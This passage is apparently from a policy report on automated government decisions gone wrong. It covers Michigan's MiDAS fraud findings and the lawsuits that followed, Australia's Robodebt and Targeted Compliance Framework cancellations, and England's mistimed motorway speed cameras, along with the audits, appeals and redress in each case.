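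In an emergency, the Supreme Court allows the state to act before holding a hearing. In *North American Cold Storage Co. v. Chicago* (1908), it held that city inspectors could, without a hearing, destroy poultry they considered rotten, because the food might poison people during the delay. If the poultry turned out to be fit to eat, the owner could sue for its value. An unemployment agency that suspects a fraud in progress might similarly justify a short hold on new payments, but it would struggle to show that a search through six years of old records was an emergency.

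A later remedy can also be enough when the state could not have known that a loss was coming. In *Parratt v. Taylor* (1981), prison staff in Nebraska carelessly lost hobby materials worth $23.50 that an inmate had ordered by post. The state could not have held a hearing before such a loss, so the Court accepted the inmate's right to sue for compensation as due process. In *Hudson v. Palmer* (1984), it extended this reasoning to unauthorised deliberate acts by officials.

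*Logan v. Zimmerman Brush Co.* (1982) makes this excuse difficult to use for software. An Illinois agency had 120 days to hold a conference on a worker's discrimination complaint, but scheduled it five days late. Under state law, that mistake ended the worker's claim. The Supreme Court ruled that a later lawsuit against the agency was not enough, because the state's own procedure had destroyed the claim. MiDAS was also an established procedure, since it applied the agency's rule that an unanswered questionnaire meant fraud.

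An official could still argue that the agency broke state law by letting a computer decide, and that its conduct was therefore unauthorised. *Zinermon v. Burch* (1990) is the main obstacle to that argument. Staff at a Florida mental hospital had apparently also broken state law when they admitted Darrell Burch as a voluntary patient, because he was too ill to give informed consent. The Court let his lawsuit proceed by five votes to four. Florida had given the staff power to admit patients, could predict that some would be unable to consent, and could have required a check at admission. Michigan had likewise given the agency power to make fraud findings. The agency knew when the software would make them, and could have had an examiner review each night's findings before the notices went out.

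### *Cahoo* and the date of the loss

Cahoo and the other plaintiffs filed their federal lawsuit in March 2017 against 19 agency staff and three contractors. In 2019 the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Michigan, allowed their main due process claim against agency officials to continue, in an opinion by Clay (2019), *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc*. At that stage the court had to assume the plaintiffs' allegations were true, including that MiDAS had cut off benefits immediately. The court rejected the officials' argument that a later appeal was enough, because the loss came from an established state procedure.

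Evidence later showed that none of the four remaining plaintiffs had lost current benefits because of MiDAS. Each had received a fraud finding about an earlier period, and the agency took money or refused new benefits months or years later. In June 2023 the Sixth Circuit ruled two to one for Moffett-Massey and Geskey, the last two officials in the lawsuit.

Chief Judge Jeffrey Sutton's majority opinion contains the best argument for the agency. Michigan sent notices and gave claimants 30 days to protest before a finding became final. A claimant who protested could take the case to an administrative judge, an appeals commission and the state courts. Sutton therefore reasoned that these four people had a chance to get a hearing before they lost anything, and that the fraud finding itself was only an internal warning. He added that he would have decided the case the same way if employees had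 done all the work by hand.

Batchelder replied that the loss happened when the agency issued the finding, since that was when it imposed the debt and disqualified the person from benefits. In her view, the only process before then was a questionnaire that did not mention fraud, and the right to appeal did not count because it came after the loss.

Sutton's reading is reasonable as an account of the written procedure, which offered something like an appeal that suspends enforcement. But many claimants did not learn of the finding until the deadline had passed. Batchelder describes thousands of letters returned as undeliverable and an audit that found more than 90 per cent of calls to the agency's helpline went unanswered. Claimants who reached a hearing could arrive without any information about the accusation. Sutton did not defend these practices, and wrote that it made no sense to let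 a computer program make findings about intent. But he found no evidence that the two supervisors were responsible for the delivery of letters or the phone lines.

The majority also did not decide whether the questionnaires and notices violated the Constitution. Under qualified immunity, officials owe damages only if they violated a right that earlier law had clearly established. Sutton found no earlier case similar enough to this one, so the two supervisors did not have to pay even if the forms were unconstitutional.

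Lawson had also refused in 2020 to certify a class action, which would have let the plaintiffs represent everyone else. The same software had applied the same rules to thousands of people, but he refused because whether each person had received actual notice depended on individual facts, which the court would have had to examine separately.

### The contractors

Suing the companies avoided some of these difficulties but raised the question of who had made the decisions. The software company SAS left the case early. According to its lawyers, BSP (2020), the court found that neither SAS nor its software had played any part in the plaintiffs' injuries.

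FAST Enterprises had a larger role. It configured almost all of MiDAS and trained agency staff to use it. It argued that the agency had supplied the logic trees and told it what to build. Lawson replied that a company can be one of several causes of an injury, and that following orders is not a respected defence. He considered CSG a closer case. Advice alone might not have made it liable, but CSG had also managed the project, and its advice had produced the income-spreading policy.

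In March 2021, Lawson refused to dismiss the claims against either company, so a jury could have decided how to divide responsibility. But in January 2024 the four plaintiffs dropped the case in return for $180,000, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *4 Michiganders falsely accused of unemployment fraud settle for $180K*. That was an average of $45,000 each before any legal fees. Lawyers for both companies said their clients would have won at trial.

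### *Bauserman* and the settlement

A separate class action, *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, began in Michigan state court in 2015. The plaintiffs sued the agency under the state constitution, so they did not have to show which official had approved a form. Anyone suing the state for this kind of loss had only six months to file a claim or give formal notice of one.

The agency argued that the six-month filing period began when it sent notice of the fraud finding. In 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court held that it began when the agency took the money. Grant Bauserman and Teddy Broe had therefore filed in time, but the third named plaintiff, Karl Williams, had not, according to a later appeal ruling on FindLaw. Dating the loss from the seizure gave workers more time to sue in *Bauserman*, but it helped the officials in *Cahoo* because it meant that the notices had come before the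 loss.

Even so, the time limit excluded many people, who could miss it before learning that they could sue. In its settlement announcement, *SOM settlement of civil rights class action alleging false accusations* (2022), the State of Michigan acknowledged that the 2019 ruling had reduced the number of people eligible for payment.

On 26 July 2022 the court held by four votes to three that the state constitution allowed people to sue for damages, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Workers Can Sue Michigan Over Bogus Unemployment Fraud Findings* (2022). Damages are unavailable if the constitution has given enforcement of the right to another branch of government, or if another branch has already provided an adequate remedy, according to the Institute for Justice's *Michigan*. The court also rejected governmental immunity as a defence to such claims. The US Supreme Court had moved in the other direction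 that year in *Egbert v. Boule*, which the Federalist Society's *State Court Docket Watch* (2022) describes as all but ending people's ability to sue for damages directly under the federal Constitution without permission from Congress.

Three months after the Michigan ruling, the state agreed to pay $20 million. A judge gave final approval on 29 January 2024, and the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024) announced payments for the first quarter of that year. By then, more than eight years had passed since the *Bauserman* lawsuit was filed, and more than ten since MiDAS was launched. People could get refunds from about 2017 if the agency's own review reversed the fraud findings against them, but the refunds did not cover the other harm they had suffered.

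Just over 3,000 people shared the settlement, although the lawyers had received 9,989 submissions from people who thought they might qualify, according to WXYZ's *3,000+ Michiganders will finally be reimbursed after wrongfully accused of unemployment fraud*. The average payment was less than $6,700 before any deduction for legal fees. The judge congratulated the lawyers on recovering at least 100 per cent for the people the Supreme Court's limits allowed them to represent, according to MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* (2024). Those people were fewer than a tenth of the 40,000 whose cases the agency had reviewed.

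Michigan has since banned fraud findings based solely on discrepancies identified by a computer. But during the pandemic, its Unemployment Insurance Agency still collected alleged overpayments from workers before resolving their protests and appeals. Another class action, *Saunders*, ended in a settlement to reimburse them, which the agency describes in *What you need to know about the UIA overpayment lawsuit settlement* (2024). The settlement was worth $55 million, almost three times as much as the *Bauserman* settlement.

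## Australia's automated welfare debts and penalties

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government spread people's annual income evenly across the year, much as Michigan's MiDAS spread a quarter's wages over 13 weeks to find fraud. It used the result to demand money from about 433,000 people who had received welfare, in a scheme that became known as Robodebt. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with power to compel evidence, began examining the scheme in 2022. That same year, another automated system, the Targeted Compliance Framework, began cancelling unemployment payments unlawfully, and officials did not stop it until 2024.

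### How averaging produced false debts

Australia calculates unemployment benefit each fortnight and reduces it as a person's earnings for that fortnight rise. The tax office's records gave earnings for much longer periods, often a whole year. For years before Robodebt, the Department of Human Services, which paid benefits and is now called Services Australia, compared those records with the income people had declared. If the two did not match, an officer looked into the case and could ask the employer for payroll records before deciding whether the person owed anything. Officers handled about 20,000 of these cases a year.

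Robodebt removed the officer's inquiry. The department sent people a letter asking them to confirm or correct the tax office's income figure online. If they did not reply, or could not show what they had earned in each fortnight, software averaged the figure across fortnights and calculated a debt from the average, often adding a 10 per cent penalty. By late 2016 the department was starting about 20,000 cases a week. It had also shifted the burden of proof to the people it wrote to, who had to find payslips from jobs they had left years earlier, although the department had the legal power to get the same records from employers.

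Suppose someone earns $2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, then loses the job and claims benefit for the second half. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume the full benefit is $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100 in that fortnight.

| Per fortnight | In work (13 fortnights) | Out of work (13 fortnights) |
|---|---|---|
| Actual income | $2,000 | $0 |
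| Benefit paid | $0 | $500 |
| Income after averaging | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit due on the averaged income | None claimed | $50 |
| Apparent overpayment | $0 | $450 |

The software calculates an overpayment of 13 × $450, or $5,850, and a 10 per cent penalty brings the demand to $6,435. The person declared everything correctly and owes nothing. Averaging also understates their income in the months they worked, but that does not help them, because they claimed no benefit then. The method is reliable only for people whose income hardly varies. People who move in and out of work are more likely to need benefit and to receive a false debt.

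### Who answered for Robodebt

The Royal Commission reported in July 2023. Its head, Catherine Holmes, called the scheme "crude and cruel" and found it neither fair nor legal. Lawyers in the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, had warned in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law. Before the report, the Federal Court had put the unlawful debts at no less than $1.76 billion, of which the government had collected about $751 million. The mothers of two young men, Rhys Cauzzo and Jarrad Madgwick, gave evidence that their sons had killed themselves after the government pursued them for debts.

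Holmes's Royal Commission called the removal of the human element "a key factor in the harm it did", but also blamed careless design and officials who suppressed concerns. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) quotes this passage.

The government began refunding the debts in 2020 and agreed to pay $112 million more, in place of interest, to settle a class action. After the Royal Commission published evidence of what officials knew, the class action's lawyers reopened the case, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another $475 million.

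A Royal Commission can question people and publish its judgement but cannot punish anyone, so individual officials faced a separate process. In 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials, including two former heads of department, had breached the public service's code of conduct 97 times. The National Anti-Corruption Commission at first declined to investigate six people the Royal Commission referred to it. The anti-corruption commission's inspector criticised how its head handled a conflict of interest in that decision, and in February 2025 the commission announced that it would investigate all six.

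### Appeals that changed one debt at a time

From the beginning, people could appeal against a Robodebt by asking the department to review it and then going to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that could replace the department's decision with its own. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor and long-serving member of the tribunal, ruled that averaged income could not prove a debt. He made the same ruling in several other cases, and other members also decided against averaging. The department kept using averaging for more than two and a half years after the March ruling.

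Each ruling bound the department only in the case of the person who had appealed. The tribunal did not publish decisions at this first level, so others with the same kind of debt, and their lawyers, had no way of finding Carney's reasoning. If the department thought he was wrong, it could have appealed to the tribunal's second level, which did publish its decisions. The Royal Commission found that the department neither appealed nor changed its practice to comply.

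Whatever its motives, the department had a strong financial reason not to appeal when it lost a case over a debt. The average Robodebt was about $4,000, while the scheme had $1.76 billion in debts. If a published ruling had even a 1 per cent chance of ending the scheme, the expected cost of appealing was $17.6 million. An agency that considered only its own revenue would give up every debt that someone contested successfully and keep sending debt letters. This problem is separate from the low appeal rates discussed earlier, because even if many more people had appealed and won, each win could still have cancelled only one debt.

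When Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court in 2019, the department recalculated it as zero, which left her with little to sue over. A second claimant, Deanna Amato, continued her case, and in November 2019 the government conceded that her debt was invalid because averaged income could not establish it. The court recorded this in a public order. By then the government had the Solicitor-General's advice that averaging was unlawful, and a class action was under way. A few days before the order, the government had announced that it would stop relying on averages alone.

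An examination of the whole scheme might have ended it earlier. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies and can open inquiries on his own initiative, published a report on the scheme in April 2017. The report focused on whether the process was fair and did not settle whether averaging was lawful. The Royal Commission later found that officials had misled the Ombudsman's office. The Commission recommended that the tribunal publish more of its first-level decisions and that the department set up a system for alerting senior lawyers to important rulings.

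### The Targeted Compliance Framework

The Targeted Compliance Framework, which began in 2018, penalises unemployed people who do not complete tasks the government requires, such as applying for jobs and attending appointments. The government calls these tasks mutual obligations. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) sets the policy, private employment services providers set most of the tasks, and Services Australia pays or stops the benefit.

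Penalties build up through a points system. A person who misses a task without a valid reason gets a demerit. After the third demerit, the provider interviews them to see whether they can meet their obligations, and after the fifth, Services Australia makes its own assessment. If both decide the person is capable, they enter the "penalty zone". The first failure there costs one week's payment and the second costs two. The third, usually the eighth overall, cancels the payment, and the person must reapply and wait four weeks without payment.

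The penalty is severe because the payment is already small. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman, most single people and members of couples received between $715.10 and $836.50 a fortnight in 2025, while researchers put the poverty line for a single adult at $978.

Compared with Robodebt, this process had several human checks. An official at Services Australia looked at the final failure and decided whether the person had a reasonable excuse. But if the official found no excuse and recorded the failure, the computer cancelled the payment at once, without anyone making a separate decision to cancel it.

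Until April 2022 this was consistent with the law. Under section 42AF(2) of the Social Security (Administration) Act, an official who found persistent failures and no reasonable excuse "must" reduce or cancel the payment. An amendment then changed "must" to "may", so the official had to consider whether cancellation was appropriate even when there was no excuse. The government's explanation of the bill gave the example of someone who misses a morning appointment but turns up later the same day.

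Officials did not begin asking this question, and the computer kept cancelling payments as before. The department identified 985 cancellations affecting 964 people between 8 April 2022 and 4 July 2024, according to DEWR's *Payment cancellation decisions for persistent mutual obligation failures*. All of these cancellations lacked a legal basis, although an official who had considered the person's circumstances might still have cancelled some of the payments.

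The Commonwealth Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, traced the failure to how the amendment was drafted. The department told him that the new wording was meant to reflect existing practice, so nobody planned to change the process. Its policy team assumed that the lawyers knew the computer cancelled payments automatically. The lawyers assumed that the policy team understood what the amendment meant, and told Anderson that they had never designed it to support automated decisions.

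### Quality checks and a ten-month delay

Neither agency's quality checks found the unlawful cancellations. The department had not changed its procedures after the amendment, so an official could follow every instruction correctly and still break the law. An auditor who checked decisions against those instructions would have passed all 985 cancellations. A sample audit can measure an error rate, as in the earlier example, only if the auditor knows what a correct decision looks like.

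In April 2020 the department's IT staff found another fault in the computer system, which had kept an estimated 1,165 people in the penalty zone for too long. Brookes, in *Compliance tech automated unlawful payment cancellations*, counted at least three such defects since 2018, for which the department had repaid 1,280 people more than $1.2 million. The consulting firm Deloitte finished a review of the whole system in June 2025. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman, Deloitte found the system increasingly unstable and could give no assurance about the integrity of its decisions.

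Outside lawyers alerted the department to the missing discretion in September 2023, while advising it on another matter. The department had draft legal advice about the risk by March 2024. Its head, the Secretary, paused the cancellations on 4 July 2024. Brookes reports that Anderson concluded the department should have acted without delay in March, and that by continuing the cancellations it had made job seekers bear the risk that these were unlawful. The department says the problem "became clear" in July.

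If the 985 cancellations were spread evenly over the 27 months, about 360 came after the first warning and more than 100 after the draft advice. Pausing would have cost little even if the lawyers had been wrong, because the government would only have kept paying about four weeks' benefit, roughly $1,500 each, to a few dozen people a month who could lawfully have lost it. If the lawyers were right and the cancellations continued, people already below the poverty line would lose the same amount, and a later refund could not reverse an eviction caused by the loss.

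After the pause, another 45 people had their payments cancelled automatically under section 42AM, a separate power that the Secretary did not pause until 24 September 2024. Staff first briefed the Ombudsman's office in late November, almost five months after the July decision.

Parliament had tried to prevent this kind of failure. The 2022 law that introduced the discretion also required the Secretary to make a Digital Protections Framework, a set of binding rules on natural justice, human rights, transparency, freedom from bias, privacy and accessibility in digital employment services. The Australian Council of Social Service (ACOSS, 2024) says it negotiated for this requirement because it feared the new law and the penalty system could together cause serious harm. The department drafted and consulted on the framework in 2022 and 2023, but after the Robodebt Royal Commission reported, the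 Secretary postponed it to keep it consistent with the government's wider response on automated decisions. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found that the delay of more than three years did not comply with the law, and pointed out that the Secretary could have made the framework and revised it later.

Anderson made seven recommendations in August 2025, including that the department make the framework and not resume the cancellations until its systems complied with the law. The department accepted all seven. By then it had also paused every other reduction or cancellation for failing to meet mutual obligations, according to DEWR's *Secretary's statement in response to the Ombudsman's report* (2025).

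### Compensation and the December 2025 report

The department reviewed all 985 cancellations, whether or not the person had complained. It began with existing records and repaid the person if the original decision had overlooked relevant information in them. By 2 October 2025, more than 600 people had received a total of more than $870,000, according to DEWR. That averages roughly $1,450 each, or about four weeks' benefit.

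The department asked the other people, more than a third of the total, for further information, because either the records were too thin to judge the decision or its first view was that cancellation had been appropriate. It asked, for example, whether they had been ill, without stable housing or experiencing family violence at the time, which might have been up to three years earlier. The department should have considered these facts before it stopped the money. As in Robodebt, a person who could not produce old evidence was likely to lose.

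Anderson's second report, published on 9 December 2025, covered the fairness of the cancellations, the role of the private providers and this repayment process. The Shepparton News reported that many people had gone to great lengths to recover their money, including producing detailed historical documents. The Antipoverty Centre, an advocacy group of welfare recipients, argued that decisions depended most on whether people could speak up confidently for themselves. It also complained that providers seemed to face few consequences for bad decisions, even though a high proportion of them were overturned. The department accepted the recommendations "as they pertain to the department" (DEWR, *Secretary's statement in response to Ombudsman’s report*, 2025), because Services Australia shared responsibility for some of them.

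A week later the government announced money for a wider compensation scheme. It also promised that human decision-makers would consider a person's circumstances, including any risk of homelessness or family violence, before "any decision to reduce or cancel" a payment for mutual obligation failures. DEWR's *An update on the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) commits the department to removing automated decision-making, but only "where required by law".

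The wider scheme covers cancellations under section 42AM from 7 December 2020 to 31 December 2025. In October 2026 the department began inviting the people it considers most likely to qualify to apply. Others can also apply, and an invitation does not guarantee payment. Officials consider whether the person had found a job, earned too much to qualify for benefit or received another government payment at the time. These questions are a reasonable way to measure a loss, and the department can answer some of them from its own data. But people who are not invited must first realise that their cancellation may have been unlawful.

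### What resumed on 26 October 2026

Two powers came back into use on that date. Under section 42AM, the department can cancel the payment of someone who does not re-establish contact after a suspension. Under section 42AG(1)(a), it can suspend the payment of someone who refuses a suitable job, or accepts one and does not start.

A person who misses an obligation or refuses a job gets a notice and has five business days to give a valid reason or start complying. If they do neither, the payment stops. They then receive a "reconnection requirement", such as contacting their provider, and have four weeks from that notice to meet it or give a valid reason for the original failure. If they do, they get the suspended money in full. Otherwise, the payment may be cancelled.

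The department had paused section 42AM because the computer had been using wrong dates to calculate the four weeks since December 2020. DEWR's *Payment cancellation decisions for not meeting a ‘reconnection requirement’ within 4 weeks* explains that the system now uses the correct dates and sends the notices as intended, and that the notices are clearer about what people must do and how to ask for a review. It does not name an official who must approve a cancellation before it takes effect.

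DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework update* (2026) says that a suspension for refusing a job depends on evidence available to the provider, who "must still attempt to contact" the person to discuss their reasons. The fact sheet does not say that a provider or official must then approve the suspension.

| Power | Consequence | Position after 26 October 2026 | Human check before the consequence |
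|---|---|---|---|
| Section 42AM | Cancellation for not reconnecting within four weeks | Resumed | No individual approval described |
| Section 42AG(1)(a) | Suspension for refusing or not starting a suitable job | Resumed | Provider must try to contact the person |
| Section 42AG(1)(b) | Cancellation for refusing or not starting a suitable job | Paused | Human involvement promised |
| Section 42AF(2) | Reduction or cancellation for persistent failures | Paused | Human involvement promised |
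| Section 42AH | Penalties for unemployment failures, such as losing a job through misconduct | Paused | Human involvement promised |

The department expects to resume the last three powers in early 2027. Simon Duggan, its Secretary, told a Senate committee that these would take longer because returning them to lawful administration was more complex.

The department argues that it should go ahead because Parliament enacted these penalties and the department has a duty to administer them lawfully. In *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration*, Duggan made the October date conditional on successful system testing and promised better guidance for decision-makers. Section 42AM also arguably requires less judgement than the power that went wrong in 2022. Whether someone made contact within four weeks is a question of fact, and that period gives them a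 chance to recover the money before they lose it permanently. Correcting the dates also removed the known cause of the errors.

Five organisations in the department's reference group on the framework objected, including ACOSS and the community legal centres' body Economic Justice Australia. Their joint statement, in the Antipoverty Centre's *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations* (2026), argues that the department has not shown how its new process prevents unfair and unlawful decisions. On the day of the restart, the Antipoverty Centre's *Today harsh Centrelink penalties return* (2026) said that the department could again cancel payments "without human oversight".

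The two sides disagree most about how to interpret a failure to reply. Someone who does not reply within four weeks may have found work and lost interest in the payment. They may also be in hospital, sleeping rough or unaware of the notice, and the computer cannot distinguish these cases. MiDAS treated silence as fraud because it could not distinguish them either. Contacting people before they lose the payment gives those who respond much of the protection of prior review, but it does not protect those who cannot respond.

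People may also find it difficult to respond. The fact sheet tells those without a provider to ring the National Customer Service Line if they cannot meet a reconnection requirement. In May 2025, about 203,000 people, or 29 per cent of those in the main employment programme, managed their obligations online instead of through a provider. The five organisations say callers to this line routinely wait more than three hours for help with unfair penalties. If so, the most important safeguard for these people depends on how many staff answer the phones.

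Section 42AM affects far more people than section 42AF(2), the power that the Ombudsman investigated. According to the Antipoverty Centre, the department cancelled more than 80,000 payments under section 42AM in one year before the pause. It cancelled about 440 a year under section 42AF(2). The department has promised human judgement for the smaller group while resuming cancellations for a group about 180 times as large. This appears to conflict with its December 2025 promise about "any decision to reduce or cancel" a payment, unless failing to reconnect does not count as a mutual obligation failure.

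The number of past errors under section 42AM is still in dispute. Economic Justice Australia estimates that about 310,000 people had their payments cancelled illegally. At 80,000 a year, the department would have cancelled about 300,000 payments between December 2020, when the fault with the dates began, and September 2024. Economic Justice Australia may therefore be counting nearly every cancellation in that period as unlawful. Even if all of them were unlawful, many of those people could have lost the payment under correct dates as well. Checking a random sample of the old cases would show how many, and would cost very little compared with inviting people to claim in batches.

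An individual appeal is a slow way to test a decision. *An Australian's Struggle for Support in a System Primed to Punish* (O'Donovan, 2026) describes a Mr R, who was granted benefit on 21 July 2025 and lost it two days later because he had not agreed to a Job Plan, the document that lists a person's tasks, within 28 days of an interview. The pauses did not protect his payment. The tribunal gave its decision on 16 July 2026, almost a year after he lost the benefit.

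The Digital Protections Framework was still a draft when the two powers resumed. DEWR had consulted the public on it in September 2026 and was considering the replies, according to its *Assuring the integrity of the Targeted Compliance Framework*. The Ombudsman can recommend that the Secretary obey the 2022 law but cannot order the Secretary to do so.

It is also unclear whether a minister will answer for the result. The Antipoverty Centre reported that the employment minister, Amanda Rishworth, told a press conference that the legality of the system was "a matter for the secretary", and the following week declined to say whether she had confidence in the system. Legally, she has a point about who made the decisions, because the Act lets the Secretary use computer programs to make them and treats the programs' decisions as the Secretary's own.

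## England's faulty motorway speed cameras

Before a driver in England receives a speeding penalty from a motorway camera, the Home Office must have approved the camera model and the police must examine the evidence in each case. Despite these checks, some cameras on motorways and major A-roads wrongly recorded drivers as speeding about 2,650 times between 2021 and 2025. National Highways, the government-owned company that runs these roads, had begun upgrading the cameras in 2019, and the upgrade left them slightly out of sync with the signs that display the speed limit.

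Because the police decide each case, these penalties, like Dutch parking charges, fall just outside the strict definition of automated enforcement. But they show how a fault can get past prior reviews of both the device and each act.

### How a camera can enforce the wrong limit

An ordinary speed camera enforces one fixed limit. On a "smart" motorway, operators in a control centre can change the limit within seconds on electronic signs above the lanes, and cameras on the same gantries switch to the new limit automatically, as the enthusiasts' site Speed Cameras UK explains. A correct penalty therefore depends on both the car's speed and the limit that applied when it passed.

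When the limit falls, drivers need time to slow down. If it drops to 50 mph when a car doing 70 is 250 metres from the sign, the car will reach the sign eight seconds later at that speed. *Variable speed limits*, a page by Highways England (now National Highways), says the police ensure a minimum delay before they enforce a new limit. Reports of its length differ. Motoring Research reported 60 seconds for the HADECS3, the original version of the camera. The law firm Irwin Mitchell's *Camera Says Yes, Computer Says No!* refers to a 10-second grace period. AutoSpies' *UK Dismantles Errant Speed Cameras After Issuing Over 2,600 Bogus Tickets* (2026), which reposts an Auto Express article, mentions a programmed delay of 17.33 seconds between the signs and the cameras. These figures may describe different versions of the camera.

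The fault caused two kinds of error, according to Lightwood's ministerial statement of 16 December 2025, *Speed enforcement on the Strategic Road Network*. Some drivers did not get enough time to respond to a new limit, and the cameras recorded others as speeding when the limit had already changed. For example, if a sign goes from 50 back up to 70 and a driver passes under it at 65 a moment later, a camera still applying the old limit records the driver as 15 mph too fast. Autocar's *Thousands wrongly fined for speeding due to speed camera fault* describes this second error. The programmed delay may also have let some people get away with speeding just after the limit fell, according to AutoSpies.

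### What the two checks covered

Type approval is a prior review of the system. Under the Road Traffic Offenders Act 1988, a court can accept a camera's record as evidence of speeding only if the government has approved that type of device. The HADECS3 received approval in 2014 (ITS International, 2014), five years before the upgrade began. The upgraded version, the HADECS3X, had type approval until November 2026.

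Approval applies to a camera model, so each individual camera also needs calibration, a regular test of its measurements. Avon and Somerset Police's *Speed camera certificates* lists approval documents separately from the calibration certificates for the cameras on the M4 and M5. In *Speed enforcement on motorways* (2026), a reply to a freedom of information request, Greater Manchester Police confirmed that its HADECS3X cameras are calibrated every 12 months, but said it held no data on how this is done.

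A camera could measure every car's speed perfectly and still produce a wrongful penalty, just as an accurate plate reader could in Dutch parking. Lord Hendy, a transport minister, told the House of Lords in January 2026 that the problem came from "the interaction of two systems" (Parallel Parliament, 2026). He said that there was an audit process for camera technology but that he could not describe it in detail. To find the fault, testers would have had to do more than check the camera's speed readings. They would have had to change the sign while traffic was passing, then compare when the sign changed with when the camera began to apply the new limit.

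The second check was a police review of the alleged offence. National Highways sends the camera's data to the local police force, which examines the evidence and decides whether to prosecute, according to the government's guidance page *National Highways variable speed camera anomaly*. An officer can reject a photograph if the number plate is unreadable. But if the record shows a car doing 65 mph in a 50 mph limit, the driver looks like any other offender. However long the officer spent on the case, they would need the sign's own log, accurate to the second, to spot the mistake.

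### Why the errors escaped notice

The 2,650 wrong activations were among about 6 million on the affected cameras since 2021. That is 0.04 per cent, far below the estimated error rate for Dutch parking charges. Not every activation leads to a penalty, so fewer than 2,650 penalties were wrongful, and Autocar's report that 2,650 motorists had faced enforcement overstates the number.

The errors were also spread across 154 cameras in 22 police areas. If each camera made the same number, it would have made one error about every hundred days. An average police force would have received about two a month, among some 4,700 activations.

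Drivers would also have had trouble noticing the fault. Someone who gets a letter days later about a 50 mph limit may assume that they missed the sign. Disputing the offence means going to court. Drivers who accept it usually get a £100 fine and three penalty points, or take a speed awareness course, which carries no points. Many innocent drivers probably accepted the offence to avoid court.

A random audit would have had little chance of finding the fault. A sample of 1,000 activations would have contained no errors about 64 per cent of the time, and a single error would have looked like a fluke. A sample drawn from the moments after a limit changed would have worked much better. If 1 per cent of activations, or 60,000, happened then and included all the errors, the error rate among them would be 4.4 per cent, and a sample of 1,000 would contain about 44 errors. A computer could also have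 easily compared every activation with the sign's log, but someone would first have had to suspect the timing was a problem.

Errors are easier to see when they are concentrated in a few cameras. *C&AG* (Cunningham, September 2026) reported that defects in just two static cameras in Ireland had invalidated more than 2,700 speeding offences, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of euros in fines. That is about 1,350 offences per camera, compared with 17 wrong activations per camera in England. The case came to public attention through a report by Ireland's state auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General. When asked in the Lords whether other enforcement cameras might have bugs, Lord Hendy offered the reassurance that the English fault had come from linking two systems. The failure of Ireland's static cameras weakens that reassurance.

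### Nine months from the first warning to the halt

Most of the dates below come from Lightwood's statement. The January 2025 warning appears in Tracey Westall's later government review of the affair, which Ames (2026) quotes in *Cover-up, spin and defensiveness do not breed confidence*, a highly critical blog post.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2019 | The camera upgrade begins |
| January 2025 | National Highways first learns of an issue |
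| 10 September 2025 | Following a challenge to a speeding offence on the M5, National Highways tells the Department for Transport about an anomaly there |
| 13 October 2025 | Ministers learn that the fault is national |
| 17 October 2025 | National Highways tells its supplier to stop sending variable-limit data to the police |
| 15 December 2025 | National Highways announces the fault to the public |

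The M5 challenge worked as a "fire alarm" in McCubbins and Schwartz's sense. Unlike the successful appeals against Robodebt, it led National Highways to check other sites, though the company was slow to do so. If the wrong activations occurred at the average rate, about 400 happened after the January warning, and about 55 in the five weeks after the department heard of the problem. Officials briefed the Transport Secretary, Heidi Alexander, in September, according to a written answer by Lightwood (2026), *Motorways*. Ministers stepped in only when they learned in October that the fault was national.

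There may have been earlier signs. Greater Manchester Police was asked whether any of its variable-limit motorway cameras had been subject to faults, reviews or anomalies in June 2024, and whether any resulting cases had been cancelled or reviewed. It answered "Yes" both times. But the questions were broad, and the force replied in February 2026, after police across the country had cancelled cases in bulk, so its answers may refer to those cancellations.

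The public heard nothing for two months after the halt. Lightwood explained that ministers did not want to undermine confidence in enforcement, and risk changing how people drove, before they had an approved solution. This is a serious argument, since announcing that the cameras were not producing prosecutions could have encouraged speeding. But people with wrongful points on their licences did not know they had grounds to contest them. Points can raise the price of insurance, and a driver who collects 12 within three years normally loses their licence.

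The solution was not ready either. National Highways' *Fix being rolled out after variable speed camera anomaly* (2025) announced a "data check" that would prevent any more wrongful prosecutions. Ten months later, the roads minister, Justin Madders, told Parliament that a solution was still "undergoing thorough testing" (Ames, 2026, *Speed camera go-slow continues*). If ministers had kept to their original reason for silence, the drivers would have waited more than a year. According to another written answer by Lightwood (2026), also headed *Motorways*, the decision also relied on a safety assessment by National Highways, which the company does not routinely publish. Outsiders cannot judge how large the danger was without it.

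### Redress, and the valid cases that police cancelled

Lightwood promised that the government would refund wrongful fines, remove the points and take steps to correct any prosecutions. The police were to contact each affected driver, starting with the most serious cases, and the guidance was for everyone else to wait. Drivers did not have to suspect or prove a mistake to get their money back, unlike many people in Australia's repayment process. According to AutoSpies, those wrongly fined had received their money by November 2026.

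The arrangement depends on National Highways having a complete list. A driver missing from the list would get no letter and would have no particular reason to ask for one. In December 2025 Lightwood told the company to extend its search back to 2019, when the upgrade began, but Westall's total still covered only 2021 to 2025.

Other losses do require evidence. In the Lords debate, Lord Young asked about people who had taken time off work for a speed awareness course, and about those who had lost their licences and then their jobs. Lord Hendy replied that drivers could contact National Highways if they had evidence of costs. Lord Burnett, a former Lord Chief Justice, pointed out that insurers often will not say how much of a premium is due to points. Hendy thought a comparison of premiums from different years would be admissible if the points were the only reason for the difference. Drivers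 could then be compensated for a higher premium, but compensation cannot fully undo the loss of a job, even for a driver who can prove it.

Most of the people who benefited from the cancellations had probably been speeding. The National Police Chiefs' Council told the forces involved to drop cases in progress whether or not the fault had affected them. Lightwood said this meant cancelling tens of thousands of speed awareness courses and discontinuing thousands of fixed penalties and prosecutions. At the average error rate, only about nine in 20,000 of those courses would have been offered wrongly.

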